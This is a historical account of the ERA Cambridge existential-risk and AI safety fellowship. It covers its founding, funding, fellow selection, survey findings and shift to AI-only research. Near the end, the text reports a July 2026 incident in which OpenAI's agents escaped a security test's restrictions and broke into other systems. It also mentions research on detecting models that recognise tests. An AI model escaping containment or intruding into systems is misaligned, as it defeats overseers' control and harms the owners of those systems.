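# ERA Cambridge and its AI safety fellowship

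## The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and its first fellowships, 2021 to 2022

ERA is a non-profit in Cambridge, UK, that pays early-career researchers to spend ten weeks on a supervised project about the risks of advanced AI. According to its *Careers* page in late November 2026, ERA has supported more than 200 researchers over six years and now runs five or more programmes a year.

The fellowship began as a summer programme on existential risk, a broader subject than AI safety. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions of people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. People in the field most often discuss advanced AI, future pandemics, nuclear weapons and extreme climate change. Nandini Shiralkar, the student who founded the fellowship, gave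 the usual case for studying these dangers in Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). She argued that people who think about global risks tend to leave out the most extreme ones, and that even a small chance of losing everyone matters enough that somebody should be working on it.

### Why funders pay for research fellowships

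The money came from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to decide where their donations or careers will do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future and therefore to preventing human extinction. The fellowship's main known funder, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025), had a longtermist team. Claire Zabel, a member of the team, explained in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that it tried to increase the number of people able and willing to work on longtermist problems, rather than make progress on those problems directly.

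Short programmes for students suited that goal on the assumption that people take up new ideas more readily while they are young and have few commitments. Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned this way when they invited proposals for outreach projects in 2021. They found support in a survey from late 2020, in which Open Philanthropy had questioned about 200 people, most of them already involved or interested in longtermist work. The survey is weak support because such a sample can show when committed people came to the subject, but it leaves out everyone who met the same ideas at the same age and lost interest.

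In its formal call, Open Philanthropy listed fellowships among the formats it would fund. It hoped the programmes would lead to careers such as AI alignment research, work on the risks of synthetic biology and senior posts in national security. It also warned applicants that such programmes could harm young people by putting them in bad environments. CERI's grant for 2022 came from this kind of outreach funding, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*.

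Cambridge already had specialists in existential risk. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the full-time team grew to fourteen, according to CSER's *About us*. CSER (2022) reported twelve papers, on subjects from volcanic risk to AI regulation, and five policy reports for May to September 2021, the months around the first fellowship. A student group in the same city could ask these researchers to advise beginners. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* describes three projects that its researchers and affiliates mentored in the second year, on state surveillance with AI, machine learning in nuclear command systems, and the screening of DNA orders.

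### The founding of CERI and the cohort of 2021

Shiralkar, then a student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021. *Announcing ERA* (Shiralkar, 2022) described CERI as a project at the university to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it. Students ran some of its activities on their own, such as an introductory course, but its flagship summer research fellowship relied on both students and full-time organisers.

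The first fellowship followed within months. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, gave the local group EA Cambridge $50,450 for ten fellows, or about $5,000 per fellow. The fellows researched existential risks for eight weeks. The fund's managers based the decision on their impressions of earlier programmes at the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, *May-August 2021*, 2021). They thought such summer programmes let people catch up with the movement's thinking and find out whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, who handled the grant, later judged that the programme had gone well, based on survey data he did not report and his "rough sense of the fellows".

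A first cohort of ten also fits the later totals. Shiralkar (2023), in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, put the number of fellows from all years at over 60 by the end of summer 2023. Trinity College counted 31 fellows in 2023 and CERI's organisers gave 24 for 2022, which makes 65 with the first ten. The figure of 24 may reflect plans from the start of summer 2022, since the list of talks from the closing symposium has only 21 names, but using 21 instead still gives a total of 62.

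### The 2022 programme

The second fellowship ran for ten weeks, from 4 July to 9 September 2022, and drew about 650 applications for its 24 places. Anyone could apply, but CERI particularly encouraged undergraduates. They made up more than 60% of the fellows. Each fellow received £5,600, meals, travel and a room at Emmanuel College, and worked from a shared office in the city centre. The programme also included talks by experts and trips to Oxford and London.

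Selection began with a written application, mostly essay questions, that took about two hours. The lead for the relevant cause area (one of the subjects into which CERI divided the fellowship) and a second reader marked each application without knowing who had written it. Interviews followed. CERI said in advance that it would judge candidates on their ability to contribute to the field and their motivation to reduce existential risks. The motivation criterion matters for the survey results below.

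The length of the application form annoyed some people. At two hours each, 650 applications come to 1,300 hours of work for 24 places. A commenter named Rina, responding to Shiralkar's December 2022 announcement, proposed a short first round and complained that even candidates who came close got no feedback. Moritz von Knebel, a fellow that summer, disagreed. He thought turning a vague idea into a written proposal had been worth the time, and would have been even if he hadn't got a place. Shiralkar replied that CERI had made the form long so that applicants would learn something about the field by filling it in.

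Each fellow had a mentor, an outside expert who advised on the content of the project. CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* offered mentors £40 an hour. Researchers who filled it in would receive a list of fellows with matching interests and could say whom they wanted to advise. CERI had no ready pool of mentors for the fifth stream, which covered topics outside the four main cause areas, so Aldred (2022) told applicants in *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* to name possible mentors themselves.

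Will Aldred, one of the organisers, also published the list of symposium talks. It covers 19 projects, two of them by pairs.

| Stream | Fellows | Projects | One of the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 6 | What industry-led safety practices in other technologies imply for governing AI |
| Biosecurity | 6 | 4 | Faster detection of disease outbreaks in West Africa |
| Nuclear risk | 4 | 4 | The chance and likely scale of an India-Pakistan nuclear war |
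| Extreme climate change | 2 | 2 | Links between research on reflecting sunlight and other catastrophic risks |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 3 | Institutions for governing space |

AI was therefore one subject among several, and its stream had fewer fellows than the ten or so CERI had expected. Outside that stream, one nuclear project dealt with machine learning in command systems and one miscellaneous project dealt with cooperation and conflict between AI systems, bringing the AI-related total to at least eight of the 19.

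According to a footnote in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022), CERI's theory of change was that the fellowship would lower existential risk mainly by training people for more useful careers, and only secondarily through what they wrote that summer. By that standard, the fellowship should be judged mainly by changes in fellows' skills and careers.

### The joint survey of 2022

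The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran similar programmes in the same summer, and both agreed with the Cambridge initiative to ask their fellows the same questions. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes SERI as a collaboration between Stanford faculty and students. The terms of the three programmes differed enough to make a comparison interesting.

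| | Stanford | Swiss | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | about 325 | about 80 | about 650 |
| Fellows | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Share of applications that succeeded | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Setting | 12 in person, 21 remote | Remote, with at least a week and a weekend together | In person |
| Stipend | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | £5,600 (about $7,060) |

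Fellows filled in questionnaires at the start, middle and end. All three were anonymous, because in such a small group a fellow's programme, cause area and gender could together identify them. Each fellow made up a private code and entered it every time so that the analyst could connect the answers. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least once and 50 completed the last questionnaire, but the analyst could match only 29 of those 50 to a middle questionnaire and 25 to a first one. In two cases, two fellows happened to make up the same code, and four more sets of answers were lost. Only the last questionnaire asked which programme a fellow was in, so the analyst could assign earlier answers to Cambridge only if the fellow had also completed the last one and remembered the code. The analyst had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but not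 run the fellowship day to day.

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Pooled across the three programmes, the average was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. Fellows also rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of a year or more in which they had a mentor but had to produce much of the thinking themselves. The pooled average for this did not change either, although many fellows' ratings rose slightly and a few fell sharply. For comparison, the organisers also asked about entrepreneurial projects, such as founding a non-profit. Comfort with those rose more than comfort with research in every programme, even though all three were research fellowships.

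Fellows were more positive when asked directly. At the end of the programme, they rated how much it had developed their research skills on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7. They ranked learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer, along with networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs.

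The clearest differences were in the contacts fellows made. Fellows who attended all or part of the programme in person finished it with about ten other participants they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about four for fully remote fellows. They expected to stay in touch with about five people, compared with two for remote fellows. Attending part of the programme in person seemed to bring most of the benefit. However, fellows were not randomly assigned to attend in person or remotely, and how they attended depended largely on their programme. Nearly everyone at CERI was there throughout, nearly everyone in the Swiss programme was there for part of the time, and only Stanford had a real mixture. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the programmes, or from differences between people who can move for a summer and those who can't.

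Fewer findings are specific to CERI. Its fellows rated their enjoyment about one point higher on a ten-point scale than fellows on the other programmes did, which may be because they lived and worked together. Most of them credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, whereas almost every Stanford fellow claimed less than half. Cambridge and Stanford fellows both put their chance of a career in existential risk about one standard deviation above the Swiss figure. CERI also seemed to do best at recruiting women, who made up between 14% and 30% of fellows depending on the programme. One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, about half of a ten-week summer of full-time work. That fellow rated the gain in research skill at 1 out of 10 but enjoyment at 7, so satisfaction scores can be a poor guide to learning. The 0.8 and the 5.7 are averages for all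 three programmes, which had 25 linked answers between them, so a modest change at Cambridge could easily have gone undetected.

### Why the averages did not move

One explanation is a ceiling effect. A person who already reports a probability of 0.8 has little room to report a higher one, and many fellows also began very comfortable with research. This would also explain the entrepreneurial result, since fellows started lower on that scale and had more room to increase. It does not explain why a few fellows became much less comfortable with research.

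Another possible explanation is that CERI picked people who had already made up their minds, since it took about one applicant in 27 and graded them partly on motivation. Naomi Nederlof, who founded the Swiss programme, wrote that her team had deliberately chosen some fellows who were less familiar with existential risk, because she expected the programme to make a bigger difference to people who were not yet committed. Swiss fellows did change their estimates more, in both directions. Four cut theirs substantially, and the largest rise in the survey also came from a Swiss fellow. The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago, where about two thirds of the participants were new to the subject, reported that participants came to see it as dramatically more important.

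The two explanations have different consequences for a funder. If the scale was too short, the fellowship may have strengthened commitment in ways the question could not measure. If the programme selected people who were already committed, it added little motivation, and its value had to come from skills, contacts and a summer spent on the subject. Fellows' accounts of what they would have done without a place suggest that many would have spent the summer differently, even if their later careers would have been the same. The most common answers were an internship in another field, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, and a job elsewhere in effective altruism.

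The remaining possible explanation is that fellows assessed themselves unreliably, which would mostly affect the findings on skill. Fellows said they had learned to do research but felt no readier to do it. They may have become more competent but no more confident, because they also learned how hard research is. Or they may have improved little and rated the training highly because they wanted the summer to have been worthwhile. The 5.7 does not show which explanation is right, because it depends on what each fellow imagined an academic internship to be like, and some had probably never done one.

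A measure that did not depend on self-rating could have separated them. The simplest option was to ask mentors how much their fellows had improved, as the analyst suggested and a reader of the results agreed. But mentors have their own reasons to be generous, and CERI could have run a stricter test. It already had an essay from every fellow, marked by two readers who did not know the author. It could have collected a second piece of writing at the end of the summer, mixed it in with the first and had both marked in the same way to compare fellows before and after. To learn whether the fellowship had caused any improvement, CERI would also have needed to follow some of the applicants it had narrowly turned down.

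## A separate organisation: funding, selection and teaching in 2023

In December 2022 the fellowship moved out of CERI. Nandini Shiralkar announced that CERI would go back to being a Cambridge student group with local projects, and that a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would run the fellowship from 2023.

Her reasons for the new name were mostly practical. People kept confusing CERI with SERI at Stanford and CHERI in Switzerland, and BERI and LERI also existed. She wanted to spend less time explaining which one she ran, and thought a new name might help her reach different applicants. Chris Leong, a commenter, preferred to keep "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar answered that leaving the city out would allow ERA to run a similar programme elsewhere. ERA probably lost little prestige that year, because it still called the programme the ERA Cambridge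 Fellowship.

### Legal status

In 2023 ERA's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a team that handles operations for other projects. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that holds the money and legal duties of a project that is not its own legal entity. Rethink Priorities had five full-time staff for this work that year and sponsored six other projects, including the AI research groups Epoch and Apollo Research. In a testimonial that Rethink Priorities published while looking for new projects to sponsor, Shiralkar said the arrangement freed her team to concentrate on the fellowship.

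ERA's present status is less clear. In September 2025, its job advert *Programme Manager / Director* still described it as "a nonprofit project". In June 2026, ERA advertised for a director of operations on the site CharityJob, in a listing labelled "Registered Charity". The new director would prepare papers for a board, make sure ERA complied with charity law and manage its licence to sponsor visas. Those duties suggest that ERA has become a separate legal entity or is becoming one. However, neither the listing nor ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* gives a charity number. The policy has no company number either, and names the body responsible for personal data only as "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship". The label on a job site is weak evidence that ERA is registered, and only an entry in the official registers would confirm it.

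### Funding from 2021 to 2026

Almost all the known money came from Open Philanthropy. It later lowered the published amounts of two grants.

| Date | Funder | Purpose | First published amount | Later amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | First fellowship | $50,450 | |
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Second fellowship | $509,543 | |
| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 2023 fellowship | $1,014,116 (£815,760) | $822,620 (£661,720) |
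| January 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Fellowship on AI | $1,015,101 (£809,000) | $832,814 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Two fellowships on AI and a conference | $2,344,072 (£1,876,458) | |

The latest figures add up to about $4.6 million. More than half of that came in the 2025 grant.

Open Philanthropy changed the January 2023 amount in April 2025 and gave no reason. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, shows the same change in its record *Existential Risk Alliance*. ERA may have spent less than it had budgeted. The amount listed for another Cambridge project, CERI, also changed. Open Philanthropy had awarded CERI £39,270 for its expenses as a student group in December 2023, and Good Ventures later listed that grant at £24,551.

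The January 2024 figures are inconsistent. Good Ventures first listed £809,000 as $1,015,101, or about $1.25 to the pound. The lower dollar figure appears with the same £809,000, which would imply an exchange rate of $1.03. Most likely, someone corrected the dollar amount without updating the amount in pounds.

The table may also leave out some funding. According to its volunteer-maintained page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, about $240,000 more than the published grant. ERA's page on the forum gave a total of about $1.75 million by December 2023, roughly the $750,000 plus the first published figure for 2023. The extra money could be a separate grant, or the 2022 grant could have started out larger and shrunk like the others. Open Philanthropy also described its 2025 grant as following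 "April 2024 support", which may be the January 2024 grant under another date or a grant it has not published separately.

The last known grant dates from 2025. ERA does not name its funders on its home page, so it is unclear who paid for the larger set of programmes it ran in 2026.

The revised grant for 2023 comes to about £21,300 per fellow. ERA paid fellows at a rate of £31,200 a year, or £4,800 for eight weeks. If the grant covered only that summer's programme, less than a quarter of it went on fellows' pay. The rest had to cover costs such as housing, food, travel, an office and a team of eight.

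### How ERA chose 31 fellows

ERA kept its application form open for 22 days and received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one cause area. AI governance received 167 applications and technical AI safety 127, together nearly half of the total. Nuclear risk received the fewest, at 51.

Applicants sent a CV, which counted for little, and answered open questions about their motivation, their previous experience and the subject of their cause area, as well as questions that tested their reasoning. ERA then invited 80 applicants to an interview of about thirty minutes with the research manager for their cause area, who would help fellows plan and finish their projects. All the candidates in a cause area answered the same interview questions.

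To rank candidates within a cause area, ERA took a rough weighted average in which the application counted five parts and the interview three. Suppose that ERA marked both stages out of ten and that two invented candidates had these scores:

| | Application | Interview | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 8 | 5.5 | (5 × 8 + 3 × 5.5) ÷ 8 = 7.06 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | (5 × 7 + 3 × 8) ÷ 8 = 7.38 |

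Amira leads Ben by one point after the written stage but finishes behind. With these weights, a candidate who is one point behind on the application needs to score more than 1.67 points higher in the interview to overtake, and Ben scores 2.5 points higher.

ERA found that application and interview scores were only loosely related and that interviews changed the order of candidates considerably. It took this as a reason to keep interviewing, since interviews that only repeated the first ranking would waste time. But a half-hour interview that mostly measured nerves would also change the order. The relationship was likely to be loose anyway, because the 80 people interviewed had all done well on the written application, so their scores on it would have been close together. To show that interviews improved the selection, ERA would have to check whether interview scores predicted how well fellows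 did later.

ERA planned for about 20 fellows, but it judged so many applications excellent that it added remote places and took 31, or 5% of applications. Scores from different cause areas were not comparable, so staff used judgement to decide how many places each area got. The cohort had 16 men, 13 women and two fellows who were non-binary or did not specify their gender. Ten fellows were from the US and nine from the UK, and no other country had more than two.

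Afterwards, ERA wanted to switch to having each person mark all the answers to a single question, so that a strict marker would affect all applicants equally and a good first answer would not influence the mark for the next. ERA's hiring software did not allow this in 2023. By 2026, ERA was using large language models to score applications against numerical rubrics. Staff test the rubrics on random samples and spot-check the scores, and people still make the decisions.

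### The cost to applicants

ERA had asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the application form. The 17 fellows who replied to a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, with a range of one to 20 hours. ERA admitted that the two-hour limit was unrealistic and a mistake. At 6.8 hours each, 631 applications would have taken about 4,300 hours, or nearly 140 hours for every place. The real total was probably lower, since the survey covered only people who had won places, and they may have worked harder on the form than most applicants.

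Rina's complaint about the 2022 form therefore still applied. She knew people who had spent more than five hours on such applications. Shiralkar had defended the long form as a way to learn about the field, based on comments from several applicants. On the lack of feedback, Moritz von Knebel, who later became ERA's associate director, doubted that individual replies were practical, because they might take one person a few hundred hours.

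The 2023 round weakened von Knebel's point. Only 23 people asked for feedback, and ERA gave it to 19 of them. More might have asked if some rejection emails had not gone to spam, which left applicants thinking ERA had never answered. Shiralkar's point has some force for people new to the subject, but it does not justify asking everyone for the full form at once. The short first round Rina had proposed would have spared the weakest applicants most of the work and still let the stronger ones develop their ideas. ERA considered adding a second stage, but it thought most of its questions were useful and wanted to shorten the form only slightly. For the fellowship starting in January 2027, ERA's *About the Fellowship* still says the first stage takes about two hours.

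### The eight weeks

The programme ran in July and August 2023, two weeks shorter than the year before. By the end of the first week, fellows had to submit an abstract explaining how their project might reduce existential risk. They presented their progress in week five, then spoke at a symposium and handed in their final work in week eight. Each fellow met a research manager weekly and, as in 2022, had a mentor. ERA had a research manager for each of its six cause areas, so the person who had interviewed a fellow usually later supervised them.

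ERA opened with a two-day workshop on the whole field of existential risk, partly because some fellows had never worked explicitly on it. Researchers from CSER, the university's existential risk centre, gave most of the talks. Over the summer ERA counted 34 speaker events, including a trip to Oxford, a forecasting workshop and a talk on negotiation by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Buck Shlegeris, who had handled the 2021 grant, spoke about AI alignment.

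ERA did not want fellows to feel they had to agree with its staff. It invited both supporters and critics of effective altruism to speak, and told fellows in a message that it had no official line on most questions. Staff thought the mix of speakers had encouraged open disagreement, but added that much depended on who the fellows were.

At the end, fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 on average and their gain in research skills at 7.1. Events scored 7.7, and most complaints were about late notice. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. ERA acknowledged that its training in research methods had been rather unsuccessful. A fellow working on the theory of AI agents needs different methods from one studying treaties, so a single workshop can't help both very much.

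The lower score matters because ERA wanted to produce researchers, and a person can learn a lot about a field without getting better at research in it. Both scores are self-ratings, though, like those of 2022. The 2022 survey used a different scale, so comparing the scores can't show whether the training had improved.

It is unclear how many of the 31 fellows were in Cambridge. ERA gave only the total in its account of the selection. In its review of the events, it wrote of bringing together 24 researchers, which would leave seven remote fellows. But 24 was also the size of the 2022 cohort, so the number may be left over from that year.

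### Could the theory of change fail?

In 2023 ERA had a theory of change, a written account of how its activities were supposed to lead to its goal. That goal was to reduce existential risk by increasing the number of capable researchers working on it. ERA had four objectives for fellows: to understand existential risk better, to gain knowledge and research skills, to find out whether a career in the field suited them, and to form connections with other researchers. It also listed the assumptions the plan depended on and how confident it was in each.

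| Assumption | ERA's confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for the fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applications |
| ERA has the money, staff and facilities it needs | High | Earlier fundraising and two previous fellowships |
| Fellows are willing to learn | High | At least 81% named research training or subject knowledge as a top priority |
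| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Answers to the 2022 survey; academic studies |
| Projects suit the fellows and resemble real work in the field | Medium | ERA matches fellows with mentors, but mentors have more say over the research |
| Trying research helps people judge whether it suits them | Medium | Fellows in 2022 valued the chance to find out; academic studies |
| Established researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers ERA could attract |
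| Fellows will stay in the field | Low | Some come to test their fit; most earlier fellows were still studying |

Some of these grounds are weaker than the ratings suggest. Hundreds of applications show that students want places, but not that the field needs more people with this training. Fellows who value their new contacts may never write anything with them. The last rating matters most, because the programme was supposed to reduce risk through the work fellows went on to do. ERA was most confident about recruiting and teaching fellows, and least confident that they would stay to do that work.

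ERA named five ways in which the fellowship could fail. It saw a moderate risk that the programme would put fellows off the field, that they would make too few useful contacts, or that they would produce little relevant research. It saw a low risk that skills training would be poor or that satisfaction would fall below a set standard. ERA also recognised that staff might chase good scores on satisfaction surveys for their own sake.

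Two of these risks partly came true that summer. ERA had planned to shift towards networking in the later weeks, but most of the networking events never happened because August was a bad month for events and fellows wanted time for their projects. Fellows did form close ties with one another, and some made useful contacts through mentors and speakers. Skills training also fell short in research methods, although ERA had thought that risk low. It is impossible to say whether either shortfall amounted to failure, because ERA had not published its threshold for failure. It kept more exact targets internally and promised details in a later evaluation.

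Career outcomes were harder to judge. ERA considered a fellow who stayed in the field a success, but a fellow who left after discovering that research did not suit them could also be one. Only those who left because the programme had put them off clearly counted as failures. ERA asked readers how it could tell real success from a habit of explaining every outcome as a good one.

Some departures can reasonably count as successes, because finding out in eight weeks that a career is wrong for you is better than finding out after several years. But that benefit exists only if the person would otherwise have stayed longer. If a fellow would never otherwise have entered the field and leaves after the summer, the funder has spent about £21,000 without changing who works on existential risk. To tell the two cases apart, ERA would need to know what fellows would have done if they had not been given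 a place.

ERA decided not to ask applicants about their other plans for the summer, because people might make their alternatives sound worse to improve their chances. That was a good reason to leave the question off the form. But ERA could have asked all applicants, including those it narrowly rejected, after it announced its decisions, when exaggerating could no longer help anyone get a place.

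## The move to AI alone and the programme since, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 ERA stopped accepting projects on biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, and renamed its programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. In a note at the end of its call for applications, ERA explained that it wanted to concentrate on AI as "an increasingly capable emerging technology", and suggested that people interested in other existential risks apply to the University of Chicago's summer fellowship.

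Most of the terms stayed the same. Fellows again spent eight weeks in Cambridge, from 1 July to 23 August, with rooms at Emmanuel College. Their pay rose slightly to £34,125 a year pro rata, or about £5,250 for the summer. The call named three partners at the university: CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI and its effects on society, and the Krueger AI Safety Lab, a research group in the engineering department. Three of the fellows were also interns at the Krueger lab. For project ideas, ERA used four types of risk from a 2023 overview by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: malicious use, races between developers, organisational failings, and AI systems that escape human control.

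### The dispute over dropping the other risks

Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows in 2023, questioned the decision in the comments. He wrote that AI had already been increasingly capable in 2023, and asked why ERA was dropping everything else now.

ERA answered that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers. ERA's office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects, which made it easy to find mentors and research managers. ERA gave more weight to its former fellows' record. Four of the six alumni stories it had published were about people who had continued with AI safety projects, which it took as a sign that people early in their careers could achieve more in AI than in older fields such as nuclear risk or climate change.

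Von Knebel and another former fellow, who had been research manager for climate change, were not convinced. The second fellow was probably Gideon Futerman, a member of ERA's 2023 team.

Both doubted the argument about Cambridge. Von Knebel pointed out that the university's AI centres had been there for years, so they could not explain a change in 2024. By the same reasoning, having CSER nearby was a case for covering many risks. Futerman thought London might have been better for a programme on AI governance alone, since Cambridge's advantage was that people there worked across different risks. He and other fellows had found it useful to have colleagues from other cause areas, and most of the events that ERA could organise because it was in Cambridge had not been about AI.

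The choice of mentors supports the critics. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 16 people, only three of them with a Cambridge affiliation, and the 2023 list has three out of 12. Most mentors could have advised a fellow in any city. ERA's argument is stronger for research managers, since four of the five on the 2024 team had studied at Cambridge, worked on a project there or held an affiliation.

The alumni stories were even weaker evidence, because ERA had chosen them itself and there were only six. If half of all fellows had worked on AI, a random six would include at least four AI fellows about a third of the time. Von Knebel added that the AI fellows had been more numerous and, as he remembered it, considerably more senior, some with several years of work experience. More jobs had also opened up in AI in the previous year than in nuclear risk or climate, although more people were competing for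 them. Futerman noted that ERA had had only seven climate fellows in total. Five had taken part the summer before, and only three of the seven had been available for work for more than three months.

Futerman also disputed that AI fellows were the only ones who went on to work on AI. He wrote that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other cause areas had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI, about the same rate as that year's AI fellows. He may have meant the nuclear stream, which had four fellows in 2022, in which case the 75% was three people. But if he was right, ERA was closing off one of the routes into AI safety.

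He still thought the change was probably justified, because AI safety and governance had more junior jobs that were clearly about existential risk, a reason ERA had mentioned only in passing. But he doubted whether ERA made much difference to who filled them. Many AI fellows might have found such jobs anyway, and he knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. If a fellow did get a job because of the programme, the next candidate might have been almost as good. Fellows in some other cause areas had less background in existential risk, so the fellowship may have changed their plans more, though with less predictable results.

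The best argument for the change is the one about jobs. In 2023 ERA had low confidence that its fellows would stay in the field, and they are more likely to stay if the field has jobs for them. Futerman's doubt about counterfactual impact is also serious, but ERA could have addressed it without keeping the other cause areas, by choosing AI fellows who were new to the subject.

Nobody in the exchange mentioned money. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, made its January 2024 grant for a fellowship on AI, so it had accepted the narrower subject before applications closed in April. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy asked for the change or ERA proposed it.

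### From existential risk to "frontier technologies"

Von Knebel found it odd that an organisation once called the Existential Risk Alliance would stop working on most existential risks, and asked whether a new theory of change would follow. ERA later changed its description of its purpose more than once.

In 2023 ERA described its mission as growing the field of existential risk research. In its call for 2025, ERA said it wanted to reduce "the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI". This aim was limited to harm from AI, but it also covered catastrophes that are not existential.

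In 2026 ERA described its mission as mitigating "risks from frontier technologies", which could include biotechnology as well as AI. By December, it called itself a "global talent and research organisation" that works to make the transition to advanced AI safe.

The phrase "frontier technologies" probably reflects ERA's new work on biosecurity more than any change of mind about AI. In its job adverts from late November 2026, ERA still described its mission as mitigating catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. But the range of projects has widened. In 2023, fellows had to explain by the end of their first week how their project might reduce existential risk. In summer 2026, one fellow, Mia Baker, worked on labour policy for the UK as AI changes the economy.

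### The cohorts since 2024

ERA's *Our Fellows* lists 28 people for 2024 and 26 for 2025. From 2026, ERA ran the fellowship twice a year, in winter and summer. The advert *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* gives the winter dates, and ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* list the fellows' names.

| Cohort | Dates | Applications closed | Fellows | Technical AI safety | Technical AI governance | AI governance |
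|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 23 August | 5 April 2024 | 28 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 29 June to 24 August | 8 April 2025 | 26 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Winter 2026 | 2 February to 27 March | 30 October 2025 | 26 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Summer 2026 | 6 July to 11 September | 12 April 2026 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Winter 2027 | 18 January to 26 March | 13 September 2026 | 30 to 35 planned | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |

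The four completed cohorts had 104 fellows. Together with the 62 to 65 from 2021 to 2023, that makes almost 170, so ERA's total of more than 200 researchers must include people from its other programmes.

The fellows have also become older and more experienced. In 2022 more than 60% were undergraduates. Judging by the fellows' biographies, about ten of the 28 in 2024 were undergraduates, and no later cohort has had more than about four. The 2025 cohort included a former US diplomat and a data analyst with 13 years at Meta, and the summer 2026 cohort included a former adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister. In 2024 ERA invited applications from early-career researchers, including undergraduates. For 2027 it welcomes researchers at any career stage and professionals from fields such as law, security and economics.

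This bears on Futerman's doubt. A diplomat who moves into AI policy through the fellowship has made a large change, which she probably would not have made without a push. But ERA also takes people already well established in AI safety. One fellow in summer 2026 had completed two other technical AI safety fellowships. In the winter cohort, one fellow worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and another worked on safeguards at Anthropic. ERA may have improved their research, but it can hardly take credit for bringing them into the field.

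Applicants now go through more stages of selection. In 2023, ERA gave about 14% of applicants a single interview. For winter 2027, it planned to interview roughly the top 20%, then hold a shorter second interview with the strongest and contact their referees.

### The fellowship as it now stands

The next fellowship runs for ten weeks from 18 January 2027. Grace Reuben, ERA's community associate, published the call for applications, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026), on 31 August. In it, ERA argued that the next two or three years could be critical and that few people had learned to work on both technical and policy questions. As an example of the danger, it cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions of a security test and broke into other computer systems.

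Fellows choose one of three tracks:

| Track | A question ERA wants fellows to study | A project from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | How can researchers measure a model's dangerous capabilities? | Finding signs inside a model that it recognises a test |
| AI governance | How can governments and companies coordinate on risks that cross borders? | Who should find out when a company's AI agent fails |
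| Technical AI governance | How can regulators identify systems that cross a risk threshold? | Whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train one model at several sites |

The last project is a good example of technical AI governance. Governments could monitor AI development by watching the large data centres where companies train their models, but this becomes much harder if developers can cheaply spread the training over many smaller sites. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards, may be easier to spread out than other kinds of training. A lawyer drafting a rule that relies on this monitoring would need to know whether it is, and finding out requires computer science.

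In practice the tracks overlap. Baker's work on labour policy came under technical governance, and a 2025 project on safety frameworks for AI companies came under technical AI safety.

Each fellow still has a mentor and a research manager. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the mentor has an hour-long call with the fellow every week and advises on where to publish the research. The research manager also comments on the research if they know the subject. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final choice, and ERA does not guarantee a particular mentor.

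ERA's *Join the Team*, its job adverts from September 2025, said that a research manager might oversee up to 15 projects. ERA now lists seven managers for the AI fellowship, which would mean only four or five fellows each in a cohort of 30 to 35. But some of the managers may work part-time, so fellows would not necessarily get more of their attention than in 2024, when five managers shared 28 fellows.

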